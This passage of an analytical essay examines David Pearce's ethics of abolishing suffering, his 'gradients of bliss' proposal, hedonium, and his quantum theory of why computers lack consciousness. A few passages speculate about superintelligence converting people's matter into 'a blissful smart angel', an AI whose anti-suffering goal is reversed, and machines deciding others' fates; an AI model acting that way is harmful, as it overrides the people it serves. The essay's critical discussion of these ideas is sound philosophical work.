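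BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?* offers a principled reason. Killing the patients might be the easiest way to abolish chronic pain, but that doesn't discredit the search for a cure, because we accept constraints on how we pursue it, such as a rule against killing people. The same applies to abolishing suffering in general. This defends Pearce's project well but not his ethic, since a strict negative utilitarian can accept a rule against killing only where it reduces suffering. A classical utilitarian who adopted the same constraint could also refuse to launch a shockwave.

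Which ethic is more dangerous therefore depends partly on timing. While suffering exists, negative utilitarians have a reason to end all life but lack the means. Once suffering is gone and a civilization can make hedonium, classical utilitarians become the greater threat. Pearce expects suffering to last for at least several more centuries.

### Why a negative utilitarian would want bliss

Pearce wants superhuman bliss, even though negative utilitarianism holds that only preventing suffering matters. He told Joy that negative utilitarians want to eliminate disappointment, boredom and "even the faintest twinge of regret" that life might fall short of one's dreams. He concludes that, other things being equal, engineering a paradise is a negative-utilitarian goal.

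This argument justifies enough happiness to prevent regret, but not unlimited bliss. Pearce imagines a civilization whose moods range from +10 to +20, where 0 is emotionally neutral, and a far-future one whose moods range from +90 to +100. People in the earlier civilization might realize that life could be better, but the thought would never take them below +10. It wouldn't hurt, so a negative utilitarian would have no reason to raise them to +90. Designers could also remove the capacity for regret without adding any pleasure.

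The 2005 essay argues more convincingly that negative utilitarians may achieve more by openly promoting the happiness that others care about, since few people find negative utilitarianism appealing. A plan that promises bliss should win more support than one that promises only an absence of pain. But this justifies offering only as much bliss as it takes to persuade people, and it no longer applies once suffering has gone. In the same essay, Pearce wrote that most negative utilitarians would probably find talk of endlessly amplifying pleasure "morally frivolous".

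To justify bliss beyond that point, he has to give happiness some value of its own. The tiebreaker does this, but it also ranks hedonium above the civilization he prefers. He can't easily appeal to knowledge or friendship instead, because he told Sosis that what matters ethically is how good experience feels, not what it is about. Without the tiebreaker, his ethic gives no reason to prefer superhuman bliss to mild contentment.

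### A policy for both camps

Pearce worries that talking about negative utilitarianism distracts from the project of abolishing suffering, and may even harm it, because people with very different secular and religious views could support that project. He hopes negative and classical utilitarians will join them in backing genetic changes that would remove the biology of suffering. These changes would give negative utilitarians what they most want and classical utilitarians a much happier population. Pearce says everyone would also keep their options open, perhaps for a long period of reflection on what to do next.

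He also argues that this would lower the risk of extinction. He associates uncontrollable suffering with nihilism and happiness with wanting life to continue, so a population of "fanatical life-lovers" should be less inclined to destroy itself. If he is right, even people who care mainly about humanity's survival should make reducing suffering a high priority.

Pearce finds this agreement between his aims and everyone else's "highly suspect", and he is right to be wary. He notes that many powerful people who aren't depressed are disposed to bring the world down with them if they fail, so making people happier might not be enough. Happier people would also still face natural disasters. Ending suffering might well reduce the risk, but nobody knows by how much, and a classical utilitarian would have to compare it with other ways of using the same resources.

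The alliance might end once suffering was abolished. Classical utilitarians would then want to replace the blissful civilization with hedonium, and strict negative utilitarians wouldn't oppose them. Only people who valued that civilization for something besides its pleasure and its freedom from pain would resist.

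## The post-Darwinian civilization Pearce proposes

In the civilization Pearce proposes, people would experience gradients of bliss, in which their moods still vary but never fall below hedonic zero. He calls it post-Darwinian because people would deliberately choose its genes and leave out the capacity to suffer that natural selection gave us.

### How gradients of bliss would work

Feelings guide behavior. Boredom makes us try something else, and the pain of a burn makes us pull our hand away. A being that felt the same whatever happened would lose this guidance, so Pearce wants to keep the ups and downs. But guidance requires only a difference between better and worse, which can lie anywhere on the scale. He therefore proposes raising the whole range until even its lowest point is pleasant.

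Pearce puts today's hedonic range at roughly -10 to +10, compared with +10 to +20 and later +90 to +100 in the civilizations he imagines. A burn that takes someone today from +2 to -7 might take someone in the +90 to +100 civilization from +100 to +91. The drop is the same nine points, but the person burned still feels better than anyone alive today ever has. In postings on his website, Pearce (2026) compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasurable throughout.

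The numbers are only schematic, and nobody knows whether a nine-point drop between two ecstatic states would make someone pull a hand away as fast as pain does. Pearce suspects that future toddlers may also need "smart neuroprostheses" to keep them safe, and he often sketches a range of +70 to +100 to allow sharper contrasts.

### Raising the set-point

In German-language YouTube replies after his exchange with the philosopher Richard David Precht, Pearce compares the hedonic set-point to a thermostat. Depressed people have a low setting and "hyperthymic" people, who are happy by temperament, have a high one. He thinks changing a small number of genes could produce hyperthymic babies, and elsewhere lists a dozen candidates, including SCN9A, which regulates pain sensitivity. In June 2026 he cited a *Nature* news report on the first precise genome editing of human embryos, which described the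 technique as far from ready for clinical use.

One difficulty is that genes often have several effects. In 2012, Pearce gave the example of mice that researchers had bred with extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might add a low-pain version of SCN9A to compensate, but that could have side effects too, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

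Pearce's main evidence that a very high hedonic set-point is livable comes from rare people who already have one. His usual example is Jo Cameron, whose mutations, according to an article he links to, leave her unable to feel pain or anxiety. He says she used to think her usual mood was normal. Her case suggests that a person can live far above the average set-point without falling into a stupor. It is weaker evidence for gradients of bliss, because she lacks pain's warning signal altogether, whereas Pearce wants to replace it with a pleasant one. Cameron also lives among people who feel ordinary pain and worry, and who can warn her of danger.

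Pearce told Joy in 2025 that researchers should study such people for "non-obvious pitfalls" before anyone builds a civilization of them. He has since warned that habitual optimism can cloud judgment, that a hyperthymic population might be harder to govern, and that people who have never suffered much may fail to see why suffering is urgent.

### Happiness without contrast

Pearce rejects the claim, made by many critics, that happiness means nothing without unhappiness to compare it with. Some people with chronic depression never rise above hedonic zero, and they don't suffer any less for not knowing how good life can be. He sees no reason why happiness should need a contrast if suffering doesn't.

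This is a good answer to the claim that feelings are purely relative. However, the example of the depressed person supports it only for negative feelings. For positive feelings, it relies on symmetry and on a few people like Cameron. It also doesn't refute the milder objection that contrast sharpens happiness without being essential to it. Pearce can accept this, since his range includes contrast.

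The writer Alex Steiner, whom Pearce quotes at length, has a different objection. He would reduce the worst suffering but keep some of the rest, because a world with nothing below hedonic zero has no tragedy, no blues and no Dostoevsky. Pearce replies that low mood today goes with loss of interest and high mood with a sense of meaning, so blissful life should feel more fascinating, and that AI can supply the masterpieces. But he also mentions that people in euphoric mania find everything fascinating, so things can feel significant when they aren't. Steiner's objection was also about what people live through and overcome, not only how it feels.

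Magnus Vinding, who edited a 2017 book of Pearce's, wants to retain a little suffering so that our successors remember why preventing it matters. Pearce imagines a curious posthuman who lowers their mood range slightly each day to learn what earlier life was like. Each day is less interesting than the last, and Pearce asks whether the posthuman would persevere or give up. If they give up while still happier than any human has been, they never find out what suffering is, and Vinding's worry looks justified.

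### Would people stop short of hedonium?

Pearce has two reasons for expecting gradients of bliss to last. People whose moods vary can still notice problems and fix them, whereas uniform bliss removes the signals that critical insight depends on. Selection should also favor such people, because minds that withdraw into constant pleasure, like wireheads, leave few descendants.

Both reasons weaken if machines do the work. Pearce says that some people might be wise to let AI think and decide for them: "Get neurochipped and bliss out!" Machines could then keep them alive and even produce their children. Selection is no obstacle to hedonium made by someone else, because the probes do the copying and the hedonium needs no desires.

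Pearce predicts that as people gain control of pleasure they will choose "ever higher hedonic dial-settings", and he asked Joy whether he would rather be a hedonic billionaire or a hedonic trillionaire. If +100 is the most any mind can feel and moods are spread evenly across the range, a range of +70 to +100 averages +85, a range of +90 to +100 averages +95, and a constant +100 averages +100. Anyone who chooses by average mood alone will therefore narrow the range until their mood no longer varies.

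If pleasure has no ceiling, people need not end up in uniform bliss. They could move from a range of +90 to +100 to one of +990 to +1,000 and keep the same ten points of variation. They could also value their friendships or curiosity enough to refuse the last few points. So the prediction leads to uniform bliss only if pleasure has a limit and people care about nothing else. Even then, each person would be choosing a state for themselves, which does not amount to converting galaxies into utilitronium.

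In his 2026 postings, Pearce goes further than his forecast. He refers to "my view that matter and energy should be optimized to hedonium", which makes his similar remark about ecstatic seizures look less like passing enthusiasm. Discussing a theory of population ethics that favors variety, he says that as a negative utilitarian he is relaxed about whether the future holds diverse lives or hedonium. He then calls it irrational to prefer the outcome that feels worse. He argues that endless bliss seems monotonous only from outside, and that nobody would be outside it. When asked to summarize his philosophy, he wrote a history of the universe in which gradients of bliss eventually give way to a hedonium shockwave.

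He calls that history wildly speculative and admits that he may have a weakness for happy endings. Elsewhere on the page he says that intelligent life based on gradients is "fine" for a negative utilitarian, and that he doesn't know whether minds will use pleasure as a signal forever. He adds that he focuses on gradients partly because they may appeal more to a conservative audience. This suggests that he still considers gradients the right project for the coming centuries but no longer thinks they are clearly better than hedonium in the end.

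Pearce has also become less sure of his ethics, and now wonders whether pleasure and suffering count symmetrically, as the classical utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held. If he came to believe they do, he would have to accept a duty to launch a utilitronium shockwave, which he has long treated as an objection to classical utilitarianism.

### Full-spectrum superintelligence

The minds Pearce expects to run this civilization would be far more intelligent than ours, in a sense wider than IQ. Pearce set out six provisional criteria for "full-spectrum superintelligence" in 2012:

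1. It joins separate processes into one unified experience and runs a live model of its surroundings.
2. It has a self, or something equivalent, to which the intelligence belongs.
3. It can take other minds' perspectives, including their beliefs about one another.
4. It can tell what matters from what is trivial.
5. It can reason and solve problems in many states of consciousness, such as dreams and psychedelic states.
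6. It has the mathematical, logical and verbal skill that IQ tests measure.

He thought that faster computers would clearly improve the last of these, and was doubtful about the rest.

Pearce also expects such a mind to be benevolent. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel something like a stab of pain when they see someone else get cut, and he imagines a superintelligence with a far more complete version of this ability. It would feel your pain as its own, so it could no more casually hurt you than you could hurt yourself. A sociopath may score well on an IQ test and know that a victim is suffering, but Pearce thinks this knowledge is incomplete and that indifference to others is a failure to grasp a fact about the world.

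If the argument is right, a mind built this way is unlikely to be gratuitously cruel. The argument offers less protection to anyone who wants to go on existing. Pearce says such a mind might turn your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", which it could regard as a kindness. A mind that feels everyone's pain also has a reason to switch off that ability, and Pearce doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

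Pearce's account of full-spectrum superintelligence conflicts with the rest of his plan. Such a mind should understand every possible first-person perspective, but Pearce told Joy that unpleasant experience should become physiologically impossible and "ultimately inconceivable". A mind that cannot feel anything unpleasant cannot feel another being's agony as its own. That may not matter in a world without suffering, but it would if these minds ever met suffering elsewhere in the universe, because they would lack the mechanism that was supposed to make them care.

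Pearce expects them to be our descendants, with rewritten genes and with AI on chips in their brains. In 2012 he predicted that humans would enter into symbiosis with machines and then metamorphose, rather than be replaced by them. His confidence depends mostly on the claim that no digital computer can meet the first criterion.

### Why he thinks computers feel nothing

When you see a red ball roll past, different parts of your brain process its color, shape and movement, yet you experience one ball. Neuroscientists and philosophers call this phenomenal binding. It can partly fail. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. Pearce asks why a brain of about 86 billion separate neurons has a unified experience rather than many tiny ones that belong to nobody.

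Pearce thinks exchanging signals cannot explain binding. He imagines replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer with a speck of experience and running the program as before. However fast or complicated the program is, he says, the specks remain separate. Without binding, there is no mind to feel pleasure or pain. On this view, even a perfect digital simulation of your brain would be a "zombie", his word for an intelligent system with no unified experience.

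Pearce believes brains have unified experiences because they use quantum superpositions. A superposition combines several possible states of a system, but physically it is a single state. If the neurons that handle color, shape and movement briefly share one, the experience is unified from the start. Digital computers work reliably only because their 1s and 0s stay separate, and on his theory this separation keeps them unconscious.

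Pearce acknowledges that this is a minority view. Computational functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of, so the right program could be conscious on silicon. They can reject the first step of his thought experiment because they don't claim that minds consist of specks of experience. Many physicists would also object to the quantum part. Max Tegmark estimated that a warm brain destroys large-scale superpositions within 10⁻¹³ seconds. Pearce accepts that the superpositions are extremely brief and compares experience to a film with quadrillions of frames per second. That might explain how each frame is unified, but a frame ends long before one neuron could signal to another, so he still has to explain how distant neurons come to share it.

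Pearce has also had to narrow his claims about what binding achieves. He argued in 2012 that it lets a bumblebee outdo clumsy robots, and that rogue AI, lacking it, would be vulnerable to human cunning. He now says that AI outperforms humans in most cognitive domains, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, surprised him. He still insists that only conscious minds can explore consciousness. That could be true, but machines without binding can now do much of what he once credited to it.

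Pearce wants an experiment to decide the matter. Molecular matter-wave interferometry detects quantum interference in molecules, and he hopes a future version will work on the brain. His theory predicts that the interference will match the structure of experience perfectly, and he says the theory is false if the interference is meaningless noise. It is unclear how to recognize a match, since he also says that science has no "Rosetta stone" for reading experiences off the equations of physics. He also proposes that surgeons replace the neurons that process color with silicon parts designed to do the same job. He predicts that the patient would complain of seeing no color, whereas a functionalist would expect accurate replacements to restore color vision.

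### Machines that make hedonium

What hedonium could be made of depends on whether software can feel pleasure. If functionalists are right, hedonium might be software, and probes could run simulated ecstasy on whatever hardware they built. Pearce thinks that hardware would feel nothing. He told Joy that pleasure and pain probably depend on special properties of carbon and liquid water. If so, hedonium would have to be something like living tissue, and much less of the universe would be suitable raw material.

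His warning about an unconscious superintelligence that makes hedonium or dolorium rests on the same theory. He also says that an AI built to abolish suffering might have its goal reversed by mistake and maximize suffering instead, but that he doesn't know how likely this is.

A machine need not feel anything to do the job right. Pearce often mentions Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human without knowing that it is playing chess. Stockfish can win because the rules define checkmate exactly. If scientists found the molecular signature of bliss, a machine could check for it in the same way. Until then, it would need conscious beings to tell it whether the product felt good.

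Pearce says that if he is wrong about binding, the project of abolishing suffering would be "transformed". People would have a duty to ensure that AI systems feel only gradients of bliss and cannot suffer, though he would leave that work to others because it is so alien to his outlook. He also sees that ignoring machines that suffer could be a moral catastrophe, a worse mistake than wasting money, perhaps billions, on caring for machines that feel nothing. That is a good argument for taking precautions now, yet he would still redirect "AI welfare" funds to other causes.

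### What becomes of existing people

Pearce often reassures people that a higher set-point would leave their values, relationships and preferences intact. But when he said this to Joy, he added that it was "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and that in practice life would change beyond imagination. When asked whether human-like minds had a place in the future, he said no: "Archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired."

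These statements conflict less than they seem to. An adult could raise their own set-point and keep their values, while their descendants made further changes over many generations until nothing recognizably human remained. "Retired" need not mean killed, since it could describe a species whose members choose different genes for their children. But someone who accepts the offer because it preserves what they care about would want to know where Pearce expects it to lead.

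Consent is harder to reconcile with his goal. Pearce says nobody should be forced to be happy, but he also told Joy that Darwinian genes will persist unless all prospective parents worldwide accept editing for their children. A single community that refuses could keep suffering in existence. He hopes "optional" suffering will come to sound as odd as optional migraines, but this leaves open what to do if some people disagree.

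### How far and how soon

Pearce's statements about space are also hard to fit together. In the 2025 interview he called exploring consciousness far more illuminating than spacefaring, and in 2026 he described the obstacles to interstellar travel by biological humans as "unfathomable". Yet in the history he wrote that year, superintelligence from Earth spreads through the galaxy and its neighbors. These statements could be consistent if AI does the traveling, since machines can make journeys that biological humans can't, and Pearce wonders what AI might do.

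Pearce sees a moral reason to travel to other worlds, which is to end suffering there through what he calls "cosmic rescue missions." He doubts there are many worlds with suffering to end, because he suspects life is extremely rare. He also asks whether life from Earth would be more likely to end suffering elsewhere or to spread it, so he wants people to abolish it here first. If machines carried out the rescues, they would decide the fate of suffering creatures when, on his theory, they have no idea what suffering is.

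Pearce has long expected the work on Earth to take centuries. He originally forecast that humans would cure their own suffering first, then that of large land animals, then that of small ones, with the last unpleasant experience occurring in some obscure sea creature. He told Joy that the order might now be reversed. Gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would, work best in animals that breed quickly, so small sea creatures might come first and human holdouts last.

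His reasons for expecting delay are mostly political. The scandal over the first gene-edited babies in China stalled embryo editing, factory farming is still spreading, and few people want to redesign wild animals. In 2026 Pearce called AI a "game-changer" and asked whether it could end suffering this century, but feared that political obstacles made the idea utopian. Even if AI designed a suitable genome tomorrow, parents would have to choose it, and testing its effects on long-lived humans would take decades.
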